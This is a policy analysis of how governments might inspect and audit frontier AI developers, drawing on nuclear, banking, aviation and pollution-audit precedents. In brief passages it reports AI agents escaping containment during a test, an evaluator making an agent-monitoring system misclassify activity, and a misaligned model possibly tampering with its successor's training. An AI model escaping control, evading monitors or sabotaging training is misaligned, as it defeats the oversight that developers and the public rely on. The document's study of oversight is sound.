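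Models would have to meet the government's safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that companies would face civil penalties for violations and that states could pass stronger laws.

The draft would also let CAISSI require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' abilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISSI to ban fully automated AI research. Enforcing these requirements takes someone on site, because an outsider who sees only finished models can't tell how a company made them.

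Most of the measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. The current Congress is nearly over, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one. If that Congress passed the bill in July 2027, most of it would take effect in January 2029. The secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but with no inspectors in place, the evidence for an order would have to come from the developer, voluntary tests or an incident.

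### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at commercial reactors in the late 1970s and expanded the program after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It has normally kept at least two at each site. They watch operators at work, check repairs and read the plant's own reports of faults. Specialists from regional offices visit for more technical inspections.

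Federal rules require the plant's owner to give inspectors free office space and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The NRC can order the plant to shut down, but inspectors do not run it. The NRC generally limits a posting to seven years to keep inspectors from growing too close to the people they oversee.

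The best-known failure of this system came at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining was holding back the high-pressure coolant, which it wasn't designed to do.

GAO reported in 2004 that the resident inspectors knew of boric acid deposits on the lid and of air monitors clogged with it. But they did not know that these could indicate serious corrosion, so they did not fully pass the information on to NRC colleagues who might have recognised the danger.

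The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had also misled the regulator about its inspections of the lid. In 2006, its nuclear subsidiary accepted that prosecutors could prove this and agreed to pay $28 million. The inspectors had good access, but they depended partly on the company's account of work they had not watched.

NRC headquarters made a separate mistake by letting the plant run until mid-February 2002, after its staff had drafted an order in late 2001 to shut it for an inspection by the end of the year. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to reduce FirstEnergy's costs had heavily influenced the decision. A commerce secretary deciding whether to delay a popular AI model would face similar pressure, however good the inspectors' evidence was.

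### Examiners inside banks

Bank examiners have more in common with AI evaluators than nuclear inspectors do, because a bank's business changes quickly and much of the evidence of danger is in its own records. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest American banks, has long had teams that each follow a single bank.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's team interviewed about two dozen people there, and its 2009 report described staff who deferred too much to banks and were afraid to contradict their superiors. One supervisor said that regulatory capture had set in within their first three weeks on the job.

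The New York Fed responded partly by hiring specialists who were supposed to be more willing to challenge the banks. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer it assigned to Goldman Sachs in late 2011 and dismissed after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* made public in 2014.

In one case, Goldman was taking a fee to hold shares for the Spanish bank Santander, which helped Santander appear to meet a capital requirement. The New York Fed's senior supervisor at Goldman privately called the deal "legal but shady". But after officials questioned Goldman about it at a meeting, a colleague suggested assuring Goldman that the questions weren't necessarily criticism, so as not to discourage it from disclosing such deals. The officials worried about losing Goldman's goodwill even though they had a legal right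 to the information.

Segarra said she lost her job for refusing to soften a finding that Goldman had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. A court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding who was right. The recordings cover one team over a few months, so they can't show how common such deference was. But they fit what Beim had heard from many more people two years earlier.

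### Rotation and distance

If inspectors grow too close to a company, a regulator can reassign them. In 2014, the economists Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi published a study of American banks whose federal and state supervisors take turns examining them, usually every 12 or 18 months. Because the rotation doesn't depend on a bank's condition, the economists could compare how the two supervisors rated the same bank.

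Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and banks failed more often in states with more lenient supervisors. The study found that state supervisors gave more weight to the local economy, but found no evidence that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Because it compares two kinds of agency, it can't show that one examiner becomes more lenient with time, but it suggests that a second examiner from a body with different loyalties will catch what the first let pass.

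Evidence on individual inspectors comes from factory audits. The management scholars Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at companies' suppliers and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. Some of those factories may have improved, although the researchers controlled for many other differences between audits.

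Keeping supervisors at a distance also has drawbacks. Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela found that when an American bank regulator closed local offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more relative to their capital and became more likely to fail than similar banks nearby. Nearby supervisors had apparently been restraining the banks, even if some had also become friendly with them.

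Rotating examiners can go badly, as it did for the New York Fed at JPMorgan Chase. In mid-2011, the New York Fed replaced nearly all of its roughly 40 examiners there, partly to prevent close ties with executives, The New York Times reported. At about that time, a JPMorgan unit was building up the trades that lost more than $6 billion in 2012. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that the team had lost knowledge of the bank because of the turnover, and that examiners had recommended a full examination of that unit in 2009, which never took place.

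An AI regulator could avoid this by replacing a few inspectors at a time. A seven-year posting would also be too long, because an inspector's knowledge of how other companies work would be badly out of date by the end. Several leading American developers have offices in or near San Francisco, so inspectors could change companies without moving, which nuclear inspectors usually can't do.

### Testing models before internal use

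On-site inspectors would be most useful for unreleased models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company developing it long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Apollo sells monitoring software and does outside evaluations, so it gains from demand for such testing. But the Hugging Face break-in supports its argument, since one of the models involved was unreleased.

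However, the SAFE AI Act's rule about testing before internal use might not have prevented that break-in, because the agents escaped during a test. If the inspectors had run a similar test with the same weak barriers, they could have caused the incident themselves. Inspectors would need authority over how the company contains its tests, as well as over which models it may use.

"Internal use" is also hard to define. A reactor's design changes little from year to year, but training an AI model produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and researchers may start using one before training ends. Evaluators could not fully test every checkpoint. A workable rule might require testing when a model first gains the ability to change important company software or run for long periods without supervision, and again after a large improvement.

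Private evaluators have already tried working inside developers. In March 2026, METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack some of the systems that monitor its AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that the evaluator could make the monitoring system misclassify an agent's activity by changing one setting, which made the activity much less likely to be monitored. METR said the flaw was far from obvious without knowledge of Anthropic's own systems. An evaluator using the public interface could not have found it.

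Working on site does not guarantee evaluators good access. METR and Redwood Research had less freedom when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI. They could not question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

### Working with the company's own tools

Inspectors who run tests on the developer's computers don't need to move valuable model weights to a government site, but the developer then controls the machines, the software and most of the records. Logs can leave things out by accident, as the flaw at Anthropic shows, and a company could also leave things out to hide them.

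The inspectors could reduce this dependence by running their own test code and choosing which logs to sample. They could also record a digital fingerprint of the weights they tested, then check that the company was using the same version afterwards. The law would need to guarantee them computing time, because a developer short of chips might otherwise give them too little to repeat a surprising result.

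Test questions are harder to protect. If evaluators run a question on the company's servers, the company's engineers may be able to read it and train the next model on it. Evaluators could run classified questions about nuclear weapons there only on a secure, separate system with cleared staff. Those tests would probably stay with NSA and the weapons laboratories.

Inspectors also need employees to tell them where to look. A developer can limit the use of such conversations, as OpenAI did in its November 2026 agreement with Apollo. Apollo can't publish information based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may report OpenAI's refusal (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). A government inspector with a legal right to interview staff wouldn't need the company's confirmation, although employees might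 talk less freely to someone who could have their product blocked.

### How many inspectors

The number of inspectors depends on which precedent the government follows. The table below assumes five companies, the number that have signed testing agreements with CAISSI. It also assumes a yearly cost of $457,000 per person, as implied by the Institute for Progress's plan for CAISSI.

| Precedent | Inspectors per company | Inspectors for five companies | Yearly cost |
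|---|---|---|---|
| NRC minimum at a nuclear plant | 2 | 10 | $4.6 million |
| Apollo's team at OpenAI | 6 | 30 | $13.7 million |
| New York Fed at JPMorgan, 2011 | About 40 | 200 | $91.4 million |

The cost estimate may be too high, since the $457,000 includes computing that the developers could provide. But two inspectors per company would be too few to cover cyberattacks, biology, safeguards and the model's own conduct. Apollo has six people working for four months on just one question, whether OpenAI's models could secretly act against their developer. JPMorgan was a much larger organisation than any AI developer, so a regulator would probably need fewer than 40 inspectors per company.

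Ten to 15 evaluators per company seems reasonable, or 50 to 75 in all. At the same rate, they would cost about $23 million to $34 million a year, more than CAISSI's whole budget. CAISSI would also need specialists at headquarters, since the people on site at Davis-Besse saw the evidence but those who could have explained it were elsewhere.

### Objections from developers

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access, though Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's first agreements fall short. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement, and a private evaluator can't stop a release. The same concerns apply to government inspectors, with more at stake.

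Inspectors may learn trade secrets by overhearing a conversation about an unrelated project or seeing how engineers solve a problem that a rival is stuck on. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, supervised rooms and limits on what evaluators can take away. European Central Bank inspectors, for example, work in lockable offices and can read a bank's systems but not change them. American law also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority.

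These protections partly conflict with rotation. Moving an inspector from OpenAI to Anthropic makes capture less likely but sends someone who knows OpenAI's secrets to its main rival. A few months at headquarters between postings would help, because details of a model in development quickly lose much of their commercial value.

Companies also fear that inspectors' notes will end up in court. Charnock and colleagues cite the bank Capital One, which a court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Federal law gives banks some protection by letting them give examiners legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. Congress could extend this protection to AI developers. But because bank supervision is confidential, the public learned about the Goldman meetings only from secret recordings, so any such law should still require regular public reports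 on what inspectors found.

Inspections also take up employees' time. Inspectors need accounts, explanations and someone to answer their questions, and testing a model before internal use could delay research. This objection is weaker after the Hugging Face break-in, because a single missed flaw can take up far more time than an inspection. OpenAI says the break-in brought great cost and delays to its research.

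The developers may object most strongly to the power to block a model. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), that would let the government stop a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

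A narrow rule lets companies know what to expect and makes political abuse harder. Such abuse is a reasonable concern after the government's treatment of Anthropic. But an evaluation usually shows what a model can do, not whether anyone is about to use it for an attack, so proving an imminent risk before release could be almost impossible. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The government could address Anthropic's concern more safely by publishing its standards and letting companies appeal quickly to a court.

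### What the state would still need

A law stationing inspectors inside AI companies would give the government early, lasting access to closed models, which none of the voluntary arrangements can guarantee. The inspectors' findings could also lead directly to a decision if the commerce secretary had the power to act on them. But the company would keep the computing power, the secure site and most of the knowledge of how its systems work.

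The other inputs would have to come from the state. Inspectors would earn public salaries while working beside people paid several times as much. They would need advice from national security agencies on which threats to test for. In theory, the law could make them independent of the developer's goodwill, but the examiners at Goldman had that independence and some still deferred to the bank. Inspectors could also come under pressure from their own government, as CAISSI's officials have.

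Stationed inspectors therefore work best when a government laboratory supports them. The laboratory could write tests that the developer has not seen, repeat important results with different staff and assess findings that the inspectors on site don't recognise. Inspectors could return to it between postings to learn new methods. Without it, they might gradually rely on the company to explain its own models, as the inspectors at Davis-Besse relied on FirstEnergy.

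## Outside evaluators and who pays them

A government with too few inspectors can rely on private evaluators. Several already test frontier models, including METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and Scale AI. Their independence depends largely on who chooses them and who pays them, and current arrangements and proposals differ widely on both.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who gets the report |
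|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | The developer | The developer | A committee of the developer's board |
| FRONTIER bill, yearly audit | The developer | The developer | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy |
| FRONTIER bill, licensed verifier | The developer, from a licensed group | The developer | The Commerce Department and the developer |
| Scale AI's agreement with CAISSI | The two organisations agreed to work together | Mostly Scale | Scale published the overall results |
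| EU evaluation contracts | The European Commission | The Commission | The Commission |

### Auditors hired by developers

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a two-page safety accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls. Finally, a committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

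The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

In early December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They set no date for the auditors to finish. Their deadline for putting minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place is 31 January 2027, so a company can choose its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will apply.

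An audit of controls also differs from an evaluation of a model. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its procedures without running the model, but would not learn whether the model can break into a well-defended network.

A developer has some reason to want an honest audit, since an undetected flaw can lead to an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. But it can replace an auditor it finds too strict. METR removes part of this problem by taking no payment, as in its investigation at OpenAI, though it still needed OpenAI's permission to conduct that investigation.

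Undisclosed funding has already caused a dispute in AI testing. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch did not say so publicly until December, when OpenAI announced a record score. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known either. Epoch later said it should have been more open. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and nobody has shown that it did, but the secrecy made its score harder to trust.

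### Verifiers licensed by the state

Two bills in Congress would require the largest developers to undergo outside assessment, and both rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the Commerce Department would license. Senator Adam Schiff introduced one of them, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December 2026. Hashim and colleagues write that it would require government approval before an advanced model is released. The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, is less strict and sets no binding federal safety standards.

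Representative Jay Obernolte introduced FRONTIER in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists three Republican and two Democratic sponsors. Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of an updated version in November, without Obernolte's formal support. The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own audit requirements for catastrophic risks, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, but the updated version would leave stronger state laws alone.

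Under the July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would hire an auditor every year. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own published safety framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

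Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough. The verifier would cover both the models the company released and those it used only internally. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its fixes, and the verifier would have seven days to say whether they were adequate. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to notify, within 72 hours, the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

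The developer would have to provide unredacted records and access to its staff and systems, or face a fine of up to $1 million a day. The verifier would have to describe in its report any important limit on its access. This improves on voluntary testing, where readers may never learn what an evaluator was not allowed to see.

The bill's standard is harder to apply than its procedure. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An expert in cyberattacks can estimate how much a model would help an attacker but has no special ability to weigh that help against future medical discoveries. A developer could win many arguments with its verifier by predicting large benefits.

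Because the developer chooses and pays the verifier, the bill relies on the threat of losing a licence to keep the verifier honest. Commerce would revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier could show that it had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives the verifier a good reason to report weaknesses in writing. The threat matters more because the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

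But a regulator may hesitate to revoke a licence if few other firms can do the work. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, leaving four large firms to audit most big American companies. In 2005, prosecutors had a strong tax fraud case against one of the four, KPMG, but settled rather than risk another collapse. The FRONTIER bill partly anticipates a shortage by requiring GAO to report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and their independence from the industry.

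Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that competing verifiers would keep improving their methods, whereas a law could lock in one method. Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, favours the bill for similar reasons and adds that private specialists have more capacity than the government. OpenAI has also endorsed the plan, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A developer might well prefer choosing its own verifier to being evaluated by the government under the SAFE AI Act.

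Competition may make verifiers more lenient, however, if their customers want to pass. In 2013, the management scholars Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel published a study of about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where drivers could choose which private garage did the test. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of cars, apparently because strict ones lost customers. Licensed AI verifiers would compete on rigour only if Commerce could recognise a poor assessment and was willing to punish it.

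Licensing would also take time. If Congress passed the July text in July 2027, Commerce would have until January 2028 to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, so the first compulsory assessments might not begin until 2029.

### Scale AI's chemistry test

Scale AI works with the American government but is not licensed by it. In February 2025, it agreed to develop tests with the institute that is now CAISI. Scale AI said that a developer could have its model tested once and choose whether to share the results with the government. It warned that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing capacity, which would be slow and costly. Scale AI stood to gain from that argument. Because developers decide what to share, officials might also see mostly good results.

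The first benchmark from the agreement, DualChem, appeared in October 2026. Its 600 questions cover chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, such as a process that could make either a useful material or a dangerous one. CAISSI chose the subject, experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

FedScoop reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. With 600 questions, a score of 67% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the best models and the typical ones. Models also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. Scale's researchers found that models were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, although they had expected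 this pattern.

A test made only of openly harmful requests could miss this weakness. But DualChem can't show whether a novice could follow a correct answer in a laboratory. That would take an experiment like the one Los Alamos and OpenAI planned.

Scale has kept the questions private. Under this kind of research agreement, an American agency can contribute staff, equipment and data but can't pay its partner. That makes the arrangement cheap for the government, which suits a center with CAISI's $10 million budget.

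However, Scale also does business with developers. In June 2025, four months after the government chose Scale as its partner, Meta bought 49% of the company for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive. The July FRONTIER text would have barred Scale from doing Meta's yearly audit because of that stake. An agreement with a private evaluator therefore needs a clause that lets the government leave and take the test questions with it if a developer buys a stake in the evaluator.

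### Evaluators hired by the European Commission

The European Commission pays evaluators itself. In 2025, its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, invited bids for six contracts worth about €9 million over three years. Five covered particular dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, harmful manipulation, and wider risks to society. The sixth was for software to test AI agents.

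The contracts average about €500,000 a year each, which would pay for little more than one person at the cost per person implied by the Institute for Progress's plan for CAISSI. European salaries are lower, but each contract would still pay for only a small team.

The European Commission's legal powers are much stronger than its budget. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's information isn't enough to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate a serious risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

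These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little experience of how they work. But the design has an advantage over FRONTIER because the right of access belongs to the Commission, which can replace an evaluator without asking the developer.

### The laboratory that tested cladding

Britain's Building Research Establishment (BRE) was a public laboratory until 1997, when the government sold it to a non-profit foundation. It then started to depend on the manufacturers whose products it tested, as they became important customers.

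In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people after flames spread through its new cladding. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found unprofessional conduct, poor oversight and a lack of scientific rigour in the Building Research Establishment (BRE)'s tests of external walls. It concluded that BRE had been too ready to accommodate its customers, at the expense of rigour and public safety.

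The worst example involved Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation. A wall containing its product failed a BRE fire test in early 2014. In May, Celotex tried again with fire-resistant boards hidden at critical points, and the wall passed. BRE's report did not mention the boards. The inquiry found that Celotex had set out to deceive its customers and that BRE had been complicit in the rigged test. BRE was owned by a non-profit, but it still needed manufacturers' fees.

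The government failed too. In a 2001 test that BRE ran for the government, cladding with the same kind of plastic core as Grenfell's burned violently. Officials did not publish the result or tighten the rules. The civil servant later responsible for the fire safety guidance had first joined the department on secondment from BRE, and the inquiry found that the department had given him too much freedom and too little supervision. A government that pays for an AI evaluation could ignore the findings in the same way, especially if only a few officials understand them.

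The inquiry recommended that a new construction regulator take over product testing and certification. Ministers agreed to the regulator in 2025 but refused to give it that task, arguing that both certifying products and policing the market would give it a conflict of interest.

### Boeing's employees as safety officials

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, delegates much of the work to the manufacturers' employees because it has too few engineers to examine every part of a new airliner. Originally, the FAA appointed these employees individually, and they reported to FAA engineers. From 2009, Boeing selected them, and they reported to Boeing managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, while the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people.

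Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused new software to push the nose down repeatedly. A House committee investigation found that a Boeing employee acting for the FAA had asked colleagues in 2015 whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure.

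These people had all the access an evaluator could want, and at least one had noticed the problem. But they had no secure way to act on it, because Boeing decided their pay and promotion. An AI auditor would be more independent of a developer than an employee is, but not much more if most of the auditor's income came from that developer.

In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees and made it illegal to interfere with their work. It also stopped the FAA from delegating decisions about critical new features before examining them itself. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation, because managers could still affect an employee's pay and layoff ranking.

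In 2019, the FAA took back the final safety check of each new 737 MAX from Boeing, and it did not let Boeing share the task again until September 2025. The FAA could take back these checks because it still had its own inspectors, but it had too few engineers to take back the certification of whole designs.

### Random auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep hired evaluators honest comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported that a plant polluted too much could expect to lose it as a customer.

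The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial, which they published in 2013. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In the control group of 240 plants, the old system continued. The other 233 plants had a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
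2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was higher than the usual price.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of about a fifth of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

The repeat measurements also showed that 59% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, while auditors under the old system had reported only 7%. A suspicious number of those auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

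Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Some auditors worked under the old and new systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the change came from their incentives rather than from hiring more honest people. Plants in the new system responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state.

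The trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Repeat checks were probably important. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and someone rechecks a random fifth of all readings, the chance of rechecking at least one false reading is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Adding government inspections was less effective. In a related experiment, Duflo and colleagues roughly doubled inspections at some Gujarat plants, but average pollution hardly changed. This was largely because officials had already been using their own judgement to find the worst polluters, so the extra visits went to other plants.

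### A clearinghouse for AI auditors

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed applying several of these ideas to AI through a federal clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from the industry to pay for audits, and choose the auditor for each audit, so that a developer could no longer replace an auditor for being strict.

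A clearinghouse that assigns evaluators to AI developers would resemble a board that the US Senate voted to create after the 2008 financial crisis. The board would have assigned credit rating agencies to new financial products, because banks had been choosing the agencies that rated theirs. Congress replaced the board with a study in the final law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the idea. AI developers might resist a clearinghouse as well.

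Random assignment works best with many interchangeable evaluators, and AI has few. Suppose there are six developers and four qualified evaluators, each barred from two developers by investments or other business. That leaves 16 of the 24 possible pairings, or an average of fewer than three eligible evaluators per developer. Random assignment would still help, because a harsh report would no longer reduce an evaluator's chance of future work. But the clearinghouse would also have to stop developers from rewarding lenient evaluators in other ways, such as buying their monitoring software.

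Individual experts also take jobs at developers. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) examines California's frontier AI law, under which developers design their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. She finds that the state needs a stronger evaluation field. By the time the paper appeared in November, one contributor had gone to Anthropic and another to OpenAI. If evaluators hope to work for a developer, changing who pays their current employer solves only part of the problem.

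Access is a bigger obstacle than the number of evaluators. Auditors in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions, and engineers could return to the same chimney to check the readings. An AI developer controls the model, so it can limit an evaluator's time, provide a weaker version or restrict the interface. A clearinghouse could rerun a fifth of an evaluator's tests fairly cheaply, but only if the developer kept the same version available.

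The fees are also a weakness because the proposal makes them opt-in. A developer with something to hide could stay out, whereas audits in Gujarat were compulsory. Even a compulsory system would need an agreed measure of danger, which is much harder to define than a legal limit on smoke. The Gujarat auditors mostly knew the truth and misreported it, but an honest AI evaluator may fail to draw out a model's dangerous ability. Better incentives would make evaluators try harder, but the tests they need may not exist yet.

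The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, which strengthens the case for private auditors under public oversight. But a federal clearinghouse could come under the same political pressure. An official who controlled the assignments could send the most lenient evaluator to a favoured company. Assigning evaluators by a published random draw and giving the clearinghouse no say over the findings would both make this harder.

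Despite these problems, central payment and random checks would be worth trying in AI. Congress could start with the FRONTIER verifiers by having developers pay into a common fund and letting Commerce assign verifiers by lottery. The bill already includes the legal right of access that the trial's remedy requires.

### If the evaluators leave

Private evaluators have advantages over public institutes. They can pay more than the civil service allows, work for several governments, and work quickly, as METR did at Anthropic. They can also publish when officials would prefer silence, as METR and Apollo did while CAISI's reports were mostly on hold.

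But governments can also lose access to outside evaluators. A non-profit may lose its donors, a developer may buy an evaluation company or hire its best staff, and a non-profit or company may decide that government work isn't worth the trouble. Under the July FRONTIER text, Commerce would still have the verifiers' reports, their written testing plans and a right to see the supporting material, which they would have to keep for five years. But it might not have anyone who could run the tests. It could order an extra assessment, but a licensed verifier would have to do it. If no verifier could take on new work at the start, the largest developers' duty to hire one would not begin.

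Britain would probably lose the least if private evaluators withdrew, because UK AISI designs and runs many of its own tests. The United States would still have CAISI, with its small staff, access agreements and benchmarks such as PortBench, and the NSA and the weapons laboratories for classified work. The European Commission would keep the strongest legal right to examine a model, but would have to find new people to carry out the examinations.
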